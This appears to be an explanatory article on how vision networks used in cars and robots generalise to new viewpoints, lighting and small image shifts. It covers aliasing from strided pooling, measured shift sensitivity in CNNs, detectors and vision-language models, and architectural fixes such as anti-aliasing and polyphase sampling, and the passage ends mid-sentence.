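# How well learned visual features hold up under new viewpoints, lighting and surroundings in safety-critical perception

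## What do "invariant" and "out of distribution" mean for a vision system?

Automated cars, camera-guided aircraft and mobile robots use neural networks to recognise what their cameras record. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the network's errors on a collection of labelled images. In use, the network must also give correct answers on images outside that collection, such as a familiar kind of object seen from a different side, in different light or against a different background. Viewpoint, lighting and background are called nuisance factors because they change the image but should not change the answer.

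In a vehicle, the network is part of the perception module, which turns sensor data into a list of objects. Each entry usually gives the object's class (such as "pedestrian"), position and size, and often its speed and a confidence value. The planner uses this list to choose the vehicle's path and speed. In the common modular design, the planner never receives the image, so if the perception module omits a person, the planner treats that stretch of road as empty.

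Suppose a team trains a pedestrian detector that also reports posture, because a crouching person will move off differently from a walking one. The team has photographs of some combinations of posture and time of day but not others.

| Posture | Morning | Noon | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | none | images | images | none |
| Walking | images | none | images | none |
| Crouching | images | images | none | none |

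The photographers also took every picture with a person in it at a zebra crossing, and every picture of empty road somewhere else. The grid follows a design that Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) used with car models and viewing angles in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. Much larger collections have the same kind of gap. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a very large web collection of captioned images, and found that most possible pairs never occurred.

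### From pixels to an answer

Most of the networks in this field are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map. A feature is any quantity the network computes from the image, whether the activity of one unit or a vector of many. In an example from the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a 3-by-3 kernel fits in 8 positions each way on a 10-by-10-pixel image, producing an 8-by-8 feature map. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a kernel that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. Each layer has many kernels, and later layers apply their kernels to the feature maps of earlier layers, so edges can combine into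 outlines and outlines into limbs.

Convolutions often have pooling layers between them, which replace each small neighbourhood of a feature map with its maximum or average. Both kinds of layer can move in steps longer than one position. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) defines this step, the stride, as the distance between two consecutive positions of the kernel. For an input of width W, a kernel of width k, a border of p added pixels on each side and a stride of s, the output has width (W − k + 2p)/s + 1. A stride of two therefore roughly halves the width and greatly reduces computation. It also discards positions, which can cause aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling a signal too coarsely for its fine detail.

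The last stage, the classifier, turns the final feature maps into a score for each class. In older designs this stage is fully connected, meaning that it arranges the maps in one long list and gives every entry its own weight. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, point out that such a classifier depends on where in the frame a feature occurs, and so loses much of the benefit of the shared kernels. The alternative is global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over all positions before classification.

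*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that cuts an image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. It converts each patch into a vector and adds a second, learned vector that marks the patch's place. Self-attention layers then update each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, computing the weights from the vectors themselves. Unlike a CNN, which has neighbourhoods and shared kernels built into every layer, a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. As a result, when the paper's models were trained without strong regularisation on the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, they scored a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size. The gap disappeared with 14 to 300 million training images.

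### Invariance, equivariance and selectivity

Write x for an image, g for a change to it and f for the network or any part of it. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021), in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, give the usual definitions for the case where g shifts the image. The function f is invariant to a set of changes if, for every g in the set,

f(g(x)) = f(x),

so that the output stays the same. It is equivariant if

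f(g(x)) = g(f(x)),

so that the output changes in the matching way. Their example of equivariance is a row of ten numbers, 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0, and the kernel 1 0 1. With a stride of one the convolution gives 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0. If the input moves one place to the right, the result is 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0, the same pattern one place further on. A convolution with stride one is thus equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the edges. It is not invariant, although people often describe CNNs that way.

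A pedestrian detector needs both properties. When a person moves left in the frame, the class should remain "pedestrian" and the reported position should move left by the same amount. Whether position is a nuisance therefore depends on the output, since it is irrelevant to the class but is what the location output must report.

For a shift, g is a simple operation on pixels, and a designer can try to build the matching property into the network. For most of the changes that matter on a road, g acts on the scene instead. No operation on the pixels of a frontal photograph of a person can recover the true side view, because the photograph does not contain the person's side. Darkening a noon picture does not reproduce headlamps, street lighting and camera noise. In these cases, f(g(x)) = f(x) has to mean that the network gives the same answer for two different photographs of the same thing. A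 network can learn this kind of invariance in training, but the structure of a convolution does not provide it.

Invariance is also useless without selectivity, which means that a detector's units respond more to one category than to others, such as more to a person than to a postbox. A detector that returns "no pedestrian" for every image satisfies f(g(x)) = f(x) exactly, for every shift, posture and hour of the day. It would get a perfect score on any test that measures only invariance, yet it never detects anyone. Madan and colleagues point out that selectivity is not enough either, since a unit may respond to only one category but do so from just a few viewpoints. For example, a unit that is active for crouching people at noon and inactive for the same people at dusk is selective, but it fails in the conditions for which the team has no pictures.

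### Three ways to be out of distribution

Statisticians treat the training images as a sample from a probability distribution, which determines how often each kind of image appears. An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. The term OOD covers several different problems. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) separates them by describing every image with a list of attributes, including its label. They assume that a given set of attributes always produces the same distribution of images, and that only the frequencies of the attributes differ between training and use.

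The simplest problem is a condition that never occurred in training. For the detector, that condition is night, so p_train(night) = 0 while p_test(night) > 0. Wiles and colleagues call this unseen data shift. They use the term only when the training data contained at least two values of the attribute, because a network trained only on noon pictures has had no chance to learn that lighting is irrelevant. Low-data drift is a milder problem in which the training set contains the condition but in far too few examples, such as a few dozen night pictures among a million.

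An unseen combination is harder to notice. The training set has crouching people and scenes at dusk but no crouching person at dusk, so p_train(crouching) and p_train(dusk) are both above zero, while p_train(crouching, dusk) is zero. An inventory of the data by posture alone or by hour alone would look complete. Data diversity is the share of combinations that the training set contains, which here is six out of nine, leaving night aside. Researchers call success on the missing combinations compositional generalisation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero and Barbiero, 2025) reports training more than 5,000 models to measure it, and still describes it as one of the key open challenges of machine learning.

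In the team's pictures, people and the white stripes of a zebra crossing always appear together, so a network can score well by detecting stripes. On real streets, people step out between parked cars and crossings are often empty, so the same network would miss those people and report pedestrians at empty crossings. Wiles and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, meaning that two attributes depend on each other in training but not in use. It can do harm even when every combination of attributes appears in training, because adding a few pictures of people away from crossings might still leave the network relying on stripes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses why networks come to depend on such cues even in easy tasks, where one would expect them to succeed.

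These faults can occur together. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes an extreme case in which all the squares in training are red, all the ellipses yellow and all the hearts blue. A shape detector and a colour detector would perform equally well on this data, because the combinations that would distinguish them are missing. The pedestrian grid has a weaker version of this problem. Since the team never photographed a crouching person at dusk, dim light is evidence against crouching in its data. A network that uses this evidence gains accuracy in training but loses it on people crouching at dusk.

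### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer says the system is meant to work, such as types of road, a range of speeds, weather and hours of light. Because the manufacturer chooses the ODD, it can include conditions that are outside the training distribution. If the ODD of the car with this detector is "city streets in dry weather at any hour", the manufacturer has promised that the system will work at night, even though none of the training images were taken at night.

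The manufacturer could restrict the ODD to the hours from morning to dusk, provided that the car can detect nightfall and hand over control or stop. This remedy is much weaker for the other two faults. An ODD describes roads, weather and light, including dusk, but it can hardly make an exception for when somebody crouches at dusk, and it cannot confine pedestrians to the crossings on a city street.

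### What accuracy on held-out images measures

Before training, developers usually set aside a random sample of their images, then measure the trained system's accuracy on them. This is called in-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard view that a good result is evidence only of performance on new samples from exactly the same distribution, then tests how much more it might indicate in practice.

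The grid shows why the certificate is so narrow. In-distribution accuracy is an average over cells, each weighted by its share of the training distribution:

accuracy = Σ p_train(cell) × accuracy(cell).

An empty cell has zero weight, so accuracy there doesn't affect the held-out score. Suppose the detector is right 99% of the time in the six filled cells and 20% of the time in the three empty ones. Its held-out score is 99%, but on a street where all nine cells are equally common, it is right 73% of the time.

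One theoretical bound is that the two accuracies can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any single event. The distance between six equally likely cells and nine is one third, so the bound guarantees only about 66% accuracy on that street. For pictures taken only at night, the distance is one, so the bound doesn't guarantee any accuracy above zero.

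Experiments on such grids show drops of about this size. Uselis and colleagues trained a standard CNN on image sets in which two factors had three values each and each value appeared in two pairings during training, as in the pedestrian grid without its night column. Accuracy was close to 100% on the pairings from training. On the missing pairings it typically fell by 27% to 95%, although in every dataset it fell by only 3% to 17% for at least one factor. The test was lenient because the experimenters used the test images to choose the best version of each network. In a sparser grid, with one pairing per value, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% with four times as many training images. Foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks, did better but were still less accurate on the missing pairings. Most of the images were simple and synthetic,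 so the figures do not carry over to street scenes, but they show that a network can score nearly perfectly on held-out images of the pairings it trained on and still fail in a neighbouring cell of the grid.

There is serious evidence, however, that models with higher in-distribution accuracy often do better on shifted data too. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set. With the axes rescaled, the points often lay close to a straight line. For 39 models that estimated the pose of household objects, tested on images rendered with altered lighting and texture, the line accounted for 97.5% of the variance. A buyer comparing two detectors will therefore often do well to choose the one with the higher held-out score. But the lines did not follow the diagonal on which both accuracies are equal,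 and the highest-ranked detector in a group can still perform poorly at night.

The ranking of models by accuracy can also change out of distribution. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on tissue slides from a hospital not included in the training data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy out of distribution.

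An average over a whole shifted test set may hide more cases of this kind. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examined wildlife photographs from an automatic camera at a location absent from the training set. Models' in-distribution and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 across all the photographs, but −0.77 within a subset of up to 1,000, about 16% of the total. The subset included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the remaining pictures looked more like the training data, with centred animals in daylight. An algorithm had searched for the subset with the lowest correlation, so the subset's size is a poor guide to how often such failures occur in the field. However, the negative correlation does not look like an artefact of the search, because random subsets kept the strong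 positive correlation and the team checked the result on models that the search had not used.

Madan and colleagues kept the number of training images constant and spread them over more and more cells of their grid. Accuracy on combinations that remained unseen rose substantially, but in-distribution accuracy fell somewhat because the training task had become more varied. A team that judged its detector by in-distribution accuracy alone would have preferred the narrower dataset.

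## Does pooling make a convolutional network insensitive to small shifts?

A shift of the whole image is the simplest nuisance factor, and designers long believed that the structure of a CNN made it insensitive to such shifts. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described an ancestor of today's CNNs and claimed that its last layer's response "is not affected by the pattern's position at all". This would have been a major advance, because most optical character readers of the time needed each character moved to a standard position first.

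The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which detect features, with layers of C-cells. All the S-cells in one plane have the same input weights, so when a pattern moves, a neighbouring S-cell responds instead. Each C-cell takes its input from a small group of S-cells and responds strongly if at least one of them does, so its response survives a small movement as long as the active S-cell is still in its group. In present-day terms, the S-cells perform convolution and the C-cells perform pooling. Deeper planes contain fewer cells, until a single C-cell per plane covers the entire input. A CNN thins out its feature maps in the same way by using strides above one, and this step breaks the guarantee of insensitivity to small shifts. Elsewhere in the neocognitron paper, Fukushima wrote more cautiously that position had little effect on the response.

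### One step to the side

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Take the row

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

and replace each pair with its maximum, which is max-pooling with a window of two and a stride of two. The result is 0 1 0 1. Now move the row one place to the left, so that the first number wraps round to the end:

0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0.

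Every pair now contains a one, so the result is 1 1 1 1. Global average pooling would turn the first result into 0.5 and the second into 1, although the two rows contain the same pattern.

Zhang splits max-pooling into two steps to find the cause. The first step takes the maximum at every position, with a stride of one, and gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 for the original row. This dense map shifts with the input, so its average stays at 0.75. The second step keeps every other entry, which gives 0 1 0 1 for the original row and 1 1 1 1 after a shift of one place. The discrepancy therefore comes entirely from discarding positions. A shift of two places gives 1 0 1 0, and the average returns to 0.5. The pooled average is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts that are multiples of two, and each further layer with a stride of two doubles that period. VGG, a widely used early CNN design, has five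 such layers, so its period is 32 pixels.

Strided convolutions have the same fault. Mouton and colleagues tabulated the outputs for the kernel 1 0 1 from the earlier example of equivariance. With a stride of two, the kernel gives 0 1 1 0. Shifting the input by one place changes the output to 0 0 2 2, which doubles the total from 2 to 4.

Average pooling preserves a row's overall average under a small shift, but only until the next nonlinear function. On Zhang's row, it gives 0 1 0 1 before the shift and 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 after it, so the overall average is 0.5 both times. A CNN applies a nonlinear function between its layers, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. If the next layer subtracts 0.5 and then applies this function, the first row becomes 0 0.5 0 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and the second becomes all zeros.

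### When global pooling is invariant

The general condition comes from Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*. Write r(x) for the value of a feature map at position x, and suppose that every layer so far has a stride of one. Shifting the image by δ then shifts the map by δ. Apart from effects at the edges,

Σₓ r(x − δ) = Σₓ r(x),

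because both sums contain the same numbers. The global average is this sum divided by the number of positions, so it is invariant too. The proof makes no assumption about the image, and the result therefore holds even for images unlike anything in the training set.

With a stride of s, the network has the values of r only at sampling positions xᵢ that lie s apart. Azulay and Weiss call the map shiftable if interpolation between the samples recovers all the values in between:

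r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

Here B is a fixed interpolation function, centred on each sample in turn. Adding up over all positions and changing the order of the sums gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The constant K is the sum of B over all positions, which is the same for every sample. The sum over the samples is therefore the full sum divided by K. By the first proof, the full sum does not change, so global pooling after a stride is invariant if the map is shiftable.

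The sampling theorem requires the sampling frequency to be at least twice the highest frequency in the map. Zhang's example violates this condition. The dense map 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 is the sum of a constant 0.75, a slow wave (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, repeating) and a fast part that alternates between −0.25 and 0.25. With a stride of two, the fast part is −0.25 at every sample or 0.25 at every sample. Because of this aliasing, it looks like a constant and moves the average to 0.5 or 1. The slow wave averages out in both cases.

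In a trained network, the same thing can happen to a unit that detects a feature such as a wheel. If the unit responds only when the wheel is exactly centred in its field of view, its feature map has a single sharp spike, which a stride of two either keeps or drops. A unit with a broader response spreads its activity over several positions, and the total can survive the sampling.

A network's combined subsampling factor is the product of its layers' strides. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the CNNs that Azulay and Weiss examined, this factor is 60. They therefore expected exact invariance only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which make up 1 in 3,600 possible shifts. For other shifts, the output may still be almost the same, depending on the learned weights. Anti-aliased networks blur each map before subsampling it, which reduces the problem but doesn't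 remove it, because later nonlinearities can reintroduce high frequencies.

By the same argument, a CNN without any subsampling should be invariant to shifts, and Azulay and Weiss confirmed this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. Their network without strides was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as the version with strides, at roughly 80%. It also stayed invariant on images they had shrunk to a size not used in training. They did not consider the design feasible for larger images because of the computation it needs.

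### How often one pixel changes the answer

The proofs establish when a change is possible, and only measurement can tell how often it happens. Azulay and Weiss took six pretrained CNNs of the mid-2010s, three from each of two software libraries, and showed each of them 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in pairs that differed by one pixel. They made the pairs in four ways:

- moving a random crop of the photograph diagonally by one pixel;
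- shrinking the photograph, placing it on a black background and moving it by one pixel;
- doing the same with a background filled in from the surrounding colours;
- leaving the shrunken photograph in place and changing its size by one pixel.

People could not see the difference with any of the four methods, but the networks' predicted class changed in about 5% to 30% of cases. The rates for five of the networks under the first two methods were as follows.

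| Network | Library | Moved crop | Moved on black background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 7% | 19% |

These rates are for an arbitrary shift that the experimenters fixed in advance, without searching for one that would fool the network as an attacker would. The two copies of ResNet50 share a basic design, but one changed its answer more than twice as often on crops, so the learned weights evidently matter as well as the design. The probability of the top class also moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, which suggests that not all the changed answers came from near-ties between two classes.

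Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and increasingly often for those trained on later layers. This increase with depth is consistent with the argument about strides.

### What augmentation teaches

All these networks were trained with data augmentation, using randomly placed and scaled crops of each photograph, so a network was as likely to see an image as the same image shifted by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that this training rewards invariance to such shifts only on the training images and does not encourage it on other kinds of images.

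This also explains why the crops and the shrunken photographs gave such different rates. Objects in a crop are about the same size as in the training images, but they are much smaller in a photograph reduced to 100 pixels on its shorter side. When the experimenters varied the size of the embedded photograph, the modern networks changed their prediction about 10% of the time near the size used in training and about 30% of the time near 100 pixels.

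Images could also be unfamiliar for reasons other than size. ImageNet photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical a test image was by comparing its features with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with the cropping method used in training.

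On CIFAR-10, augmenting the training set with shrunken and shifted images made networks less sensitive to shifts of shrunken images, but helped little outside the range of changes used in training. This could be a problem for road cameras, because a detector trained mainly on large, central figures may have learned little invariance for a pedestrian who is far away and near the edge of the frame. A team can add such pictures to the training set, but the invariance then comes from the data and covers only about the same range of sizes and positions as the training images.

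### Pooling and deformation

When a person walks, the limbs move by different amounts and the outline changes shape. People have long credited pooling with absorbing such deformations too. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*. They laid a 5-by-5 grid of points over an ImageNet photograph, moved each point at random by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and warped the image smoothly to match. They then measured how much a layer's features changed, as a fraction of the typical distance between the features of two unrelated photographs.

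Before training, networks with max-pooling were more stable than networks without it, as the traditional view predicts. Training made the pooling networks less stable, and they ended up with almost the same stability at each layer as networks that used strided convolutions instead. On CIFAR-10, five ways of downsampling the feature maps led to similar stability after training, including one that kept only the top left value of every 2-by-2 block. Pooling had made the untrained network more stable than the task required, and training reduced this excess stability, which matters because a classifier that ignored every change of shape would lose some of its selectivity.

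The smoothness of the kernels mattered more than pooling. In a smooth kernel, neighbouring weights are similar, so the convolution acts partly as a blur. When Ruderman and colleagues smoothed the random kernels of an untrained network, it became more stable, and networks trained to recognise more strongly deformed digits learned smoother kernels. This fits the sampling argument, because smooth kernels suppress the high frequencies that cause aliasing. However, all the networks compared discarded positions somewhere, so the experiment compared ways of subsampling but did not test networks without it. It also measured how far features moved on average, and the predicted class can still change occasionally when that average is small.

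Pooling can still help if the window is wide enough for the stride, because a wider window makes neighbouring values more alike. Mouton and colleagues illustrate this with the row 2 2 3 3 1 1 2 2. Taking every second number gives 2 3 1 2 both before and after a shift of one, because the numbers come in equal pairs. In small CNNs that reduced CIFAR-10 images by a factor of eight, the similarity between a network's outputs before and after shifts of up to 10 pixels rose from 0.61 with 2-by-2 windows to 0.79 with 5-by-5 windows. A similarity of 1 would mean the outputs were in the same proportions. But the wider windows made the networks less accurate on new images.

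### Object detectors

An object detector's boxes should be equivariant, meaning that a one-pixel shift of the image should move them by one pixel and change nothing else. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, tested this on three detectors with different designs. They placed each photograph from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, in a black frame at four positions no more than one pixel apart horizontally and vertically. For each photograph, they then selected the position that most helped the detector's overall score, and in a second run the position that most hurt it.

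The score was average precision, which combines the fraction of reported boxes that are correct with the fraction of real objects the detector finds. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

| Detector | Original images | Worst positions | Best positions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
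| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The gaps are about as large as the differences between the detectors. With the best positions, RetinaNet reaches the score that Faster R-CNN gets on the original images, so a buyer who ranks detectors by a few points of average precision is relying on differences that a one-pixel shift can produce. In one of the paper's examples, a detector labels the same animal an elephant at one position and a cow at another.

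The gap between the best and worst scores measures how much alignment can matter, not the loss to expect in use, because no camera would land on the worst position for every image. The scores on the original images lie roughly midway between the two. The gap also widens as larger shifts are allowed. For RetinaNet on 100 images, it grew from 6.2 points with shifts of up to one pixel to 21.5 points with shifts of up to 15 pixels. On a moving vehicle, the alignment changes from frame to frame, so an object missed in one frame may be detected in the next. Manfredi and Wang worked with still photographs, so their figures don't show how often that would happen.

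Their tests of possible causes suggest that photographers' habits don't fully explain the gaps. Aerial photographs have no preferred subject in the middle, yet detectors trained and tested on them had gaps of 4.8 to 5.8 points. CenterNet, the only one of the three detectors trained with extensive augmentation, had the largest gap on COCO. The detectors' coarse output grid was another possible cause, but giving CenterNet a full-resolution grid only narrowed its gap from 8.1 to 7.6 points. Anti-aliased layers had a larger effect, reducing Faster R-CNN's gap from 6.4 to 4.6. Combining the detections from all four positions raised CenterNet's score by 2.2 points but took four times the computation, which is a lot for a system that has to react in real time.

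### Larger and newer models

Part of the sensitivity in older designs comes from the fully connected classifier, and Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured the effect of replacing it with global average pooling. They used a pretrained VGG-16 on 160 ImageNet classes and shifted the images by up to 50 pixels in each direction, filling the gap with a repeat of the same image. With the ordinary classifier, accuracy was on average nine percentage points lower than on centred images. A variant that pools globally after every max-pooling layer and passes on only these averages lost five points. A simpler variant with one global average at the end lost six points and needed 82,080 trainable weights instead of 5.2 million. A third variant, which added the averages but kept the full position-dependent list of features, still lost nine points. Removing the dependence on position therefore seems to matter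 more than adding pooled features.

The remaining sensitivity to shifts showed the pattern expected from aliasing. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, accuracy rose and fell periodically as the digit moved, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the pooling size. This happened with pooling sizes of two, three and four pixels. Global average pooling could not remove the pattern, which also appears on a smaller scale in Zhang's row of eight numbers.

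Vision transformers don't use pooling in the usual sense, but cutting an image into 16-by-16 patches is also a form of subsampling, so a one-pixel shift slightly changes the contents of every patch. In the baseline test in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), the predictions of a small transformer called XCiT-Nano stayed the same for only 83.7% of images after a random shift with wrap-around.

Training on far more images has made some models less sensitive to small shifts, but not others. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved a crop by one pixel within a larger photograph, so that a new strip of the scene came into view, as it does when a camera turns slightly. The predicted class changed in 5.5% of cases for ResNet50 and in 2.4% for DINOv2, a foundation model pretrained on unlabelled images. For OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images, it changed in 5.6%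 of cases, no better than for ResNet50, a much older CNN.

The features were less stable than the predicted classes. Shifman and Weiss used each model's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. With DINOv2's features, at least one of the one-pixel shifts changed the closest match for about 38% of the test images. The test is strict because many pictures of the same class are almost equally similar, but it matters for any perception module that passes such features to other components.

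Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are also sensitive to small shifts. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. It answered yes, then no after a two-pixel shift. The answer probabilities varied widely from one shift to the next, so the change was not just a small fluctuation around 50%.

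In the main experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with wrap-around. For five open models, a single shift changed the answer in 4% to 8% of cases, and 11% to 24% of images had at least one shift that changed the answer. On a smaller sample of 560, that share of images was 19% for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both have since had several successors, so the rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025. The questions also came from a benchmark designed to be difficult, and the unstable answers were more often wrong to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 88% of the questions where its answer stayed the same under all the visual changes in the study, compared with 79% overall. On another benchmark with a wider range of tasks, shifts affected 14% of that model's answers about the general scene and 31% of its answers to counting questions.

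## Can a network be built so that its invariance is guaranteed?

Avoiding subsampling takes too much computation for large images, so designers have looked for ways to subsample and still guarantee invariance. Such a guarantee follows from the network's structure and holds for any weights and any image. It differs from learned invariance and from formal verification, which proves something about one trained network.

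### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang inserted a blur between the two steps of max-pooling. The blur replaces each number in the dense map with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The map from the earlier example, 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, becomes

0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75.

Keeping every other entry now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1, or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 after a shift of one place. Both rows average 0.75, whereas without the blur the averages were 0.5 and 1. The same repair can be applied to a strided convolution. The layer runs with a stride of one, applies its nonlinear function, blurs the result and then discards positions.

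As with average pooling, however, the averages may no longer be equal after the next nonlinear function. Azulay and Weiss show that this also happens with a wider blur whose weights are 1 4 6 4 1. After blurring and subsampling, a row with a single spike becomes 0 4 4 0 for one position of the spike and 1 6 1 0 for the next, with a total of 8 both times. If the next layer passes on only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. A stronger blur doesn't solve the problem. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that even a perfect filter leaves two different sets of samples, and a threshold affects them differently.

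Blurring therefore protects the average of one layer's output, but not the whole network's output. *Frequency Pooling* (Zhang, 2021), by a different Zhang, removes the excess frequencies completely instead of damping them. The paper proves that one such layer is equivariant to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, but that several such layers in succession may not be.

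Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, proved a weaker property for networks that subsample but have smooth kernels, built from a Gaussian bell curve and its derivatives. If F is the pooled output and the image moves by s pixels, then

|F(shifted image) − F(image)| ≤ C|s|.

The output can change by at most a constant C times the size of the shift. For a single layer, however, C grows with the number of positions in the feature map, so the bound may be too loose to guarantee that a one-pixel shift leaves the predicted class unchanged.

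In practice, blurring helps a little. Zhang measured how often ResNet50 assigned the same class to two shifted crops of the same ImageNet photograph. Blurs two, three and five pixels wide raised this consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. The blurs also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring discards detail. Azulay and Weiss then tested anti-aliased networks on shrunken photographs against a black background. A one-pixel shift still changed the answer in about 15% of cases, compared with 18% to 20% for the ordinary PyTorch networks. For crops of the least typical photographs, the anti-aliased networks' rate reached 20%.

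### Choosing the grid from the signal

A layer with a stride of two could keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, but ordinary networks always keep the same ones. Chaman and Dokmanić make the choice depend on the numbers themselves. Their adaptive polyphase sampling has three steps:

1. Split the feature map into all its possible subsamples. A row has two with a stride of two, and an image has four.
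2. Add up the squares of the entries in each subsample.
3. Pass on the subsample with the largest sum and discard the others.

The dense map 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 splits into two subsamples, 0 1 0 1, which sums to 2, and 1 1 1 1, which sums to 4. The layer keeps 1 1 1 1. A shift of one place swaps the subsamples between the even and odd positions, but the layer still keeps 1 1 1 1. The next nonlinear function therefore receives the same numbers and cannot create a difference, the way it can after a blur.

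If the network ends with global average pooling, its output is exactly the same after any cyclic shift by a whole number of pixels, even before training. The only exception is a tie between two subsamples, which is very unlikely with real images.

The example also shows that aliasing remains. The chosen row averages 1 while the dense map averages 0.75, so the layer distorts the signal, though in the same way every time. A half-pixel shift changes the pixel values themselves, so the layer has a new set of subsamples to choose from and the guarantee no longer applies. A moving camera will rarely shift the image by exactly a whole number of pixels.

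Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) use a different method to get a similar guarantee in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*. Their layer finds the largest value in the feature map, describes the map around that point as a weighted sum of smooth, wave-like functions, and reconstructs a smaller map from the description. Because the description is always centred on the largest value, a cyclic shift by whole pixels has no effect as long as that value is unique.

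On CIFAR-10, shifting the images changed none of the predictions of four ResNets with this layer, and the same was true with polyphase sampling. ResNet-18 reached 95.5% accuracy with the new layer, compared with 94.5% with polyphase sampling and 92.0% with ordinary pooling. With ResNet-20, the new layer and polyphase sampling both reached about 91.7%. Both methods took roughly ten times as long as max-pooling in a timing test on 32-by-32-pixel images.

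Singh and colleagues also turned the test images upside down. The network's answers stayed 100% consistent under shifts, but fewer than half were correct. Guaranteed invariance to one nuisance factor therefore does not ensure invariance to another, and a network can give the same wrong answer at every position.

### Networks without aliasing

Guaranteeing invariance to shifts of a fraction of a pixel first requires defining such a shift. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) treats the pixels as samples of a smooth curve that has no frequencies above half the sampling rate. Only one such curve fits the samples, so moving it by half a pixel and sampling it again gives the shifted image. If every layer preserves this link between samples and curve, the feature maps are equivariant to any shift, and global average pooling then makes the output invariant.

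Subsampling preserves the link if the layer first removes all frequencies that the coarser grid cannot represent. Nonlinear functions are harder to repair. Replacing negative values with zero puts sharp corners in the curve, and a sharp corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies, which cause aliasing on any grid, however fine. A polynomial raises frequencies only by a limited factor. Squaring a wave, for example, at most doubles its frequency:

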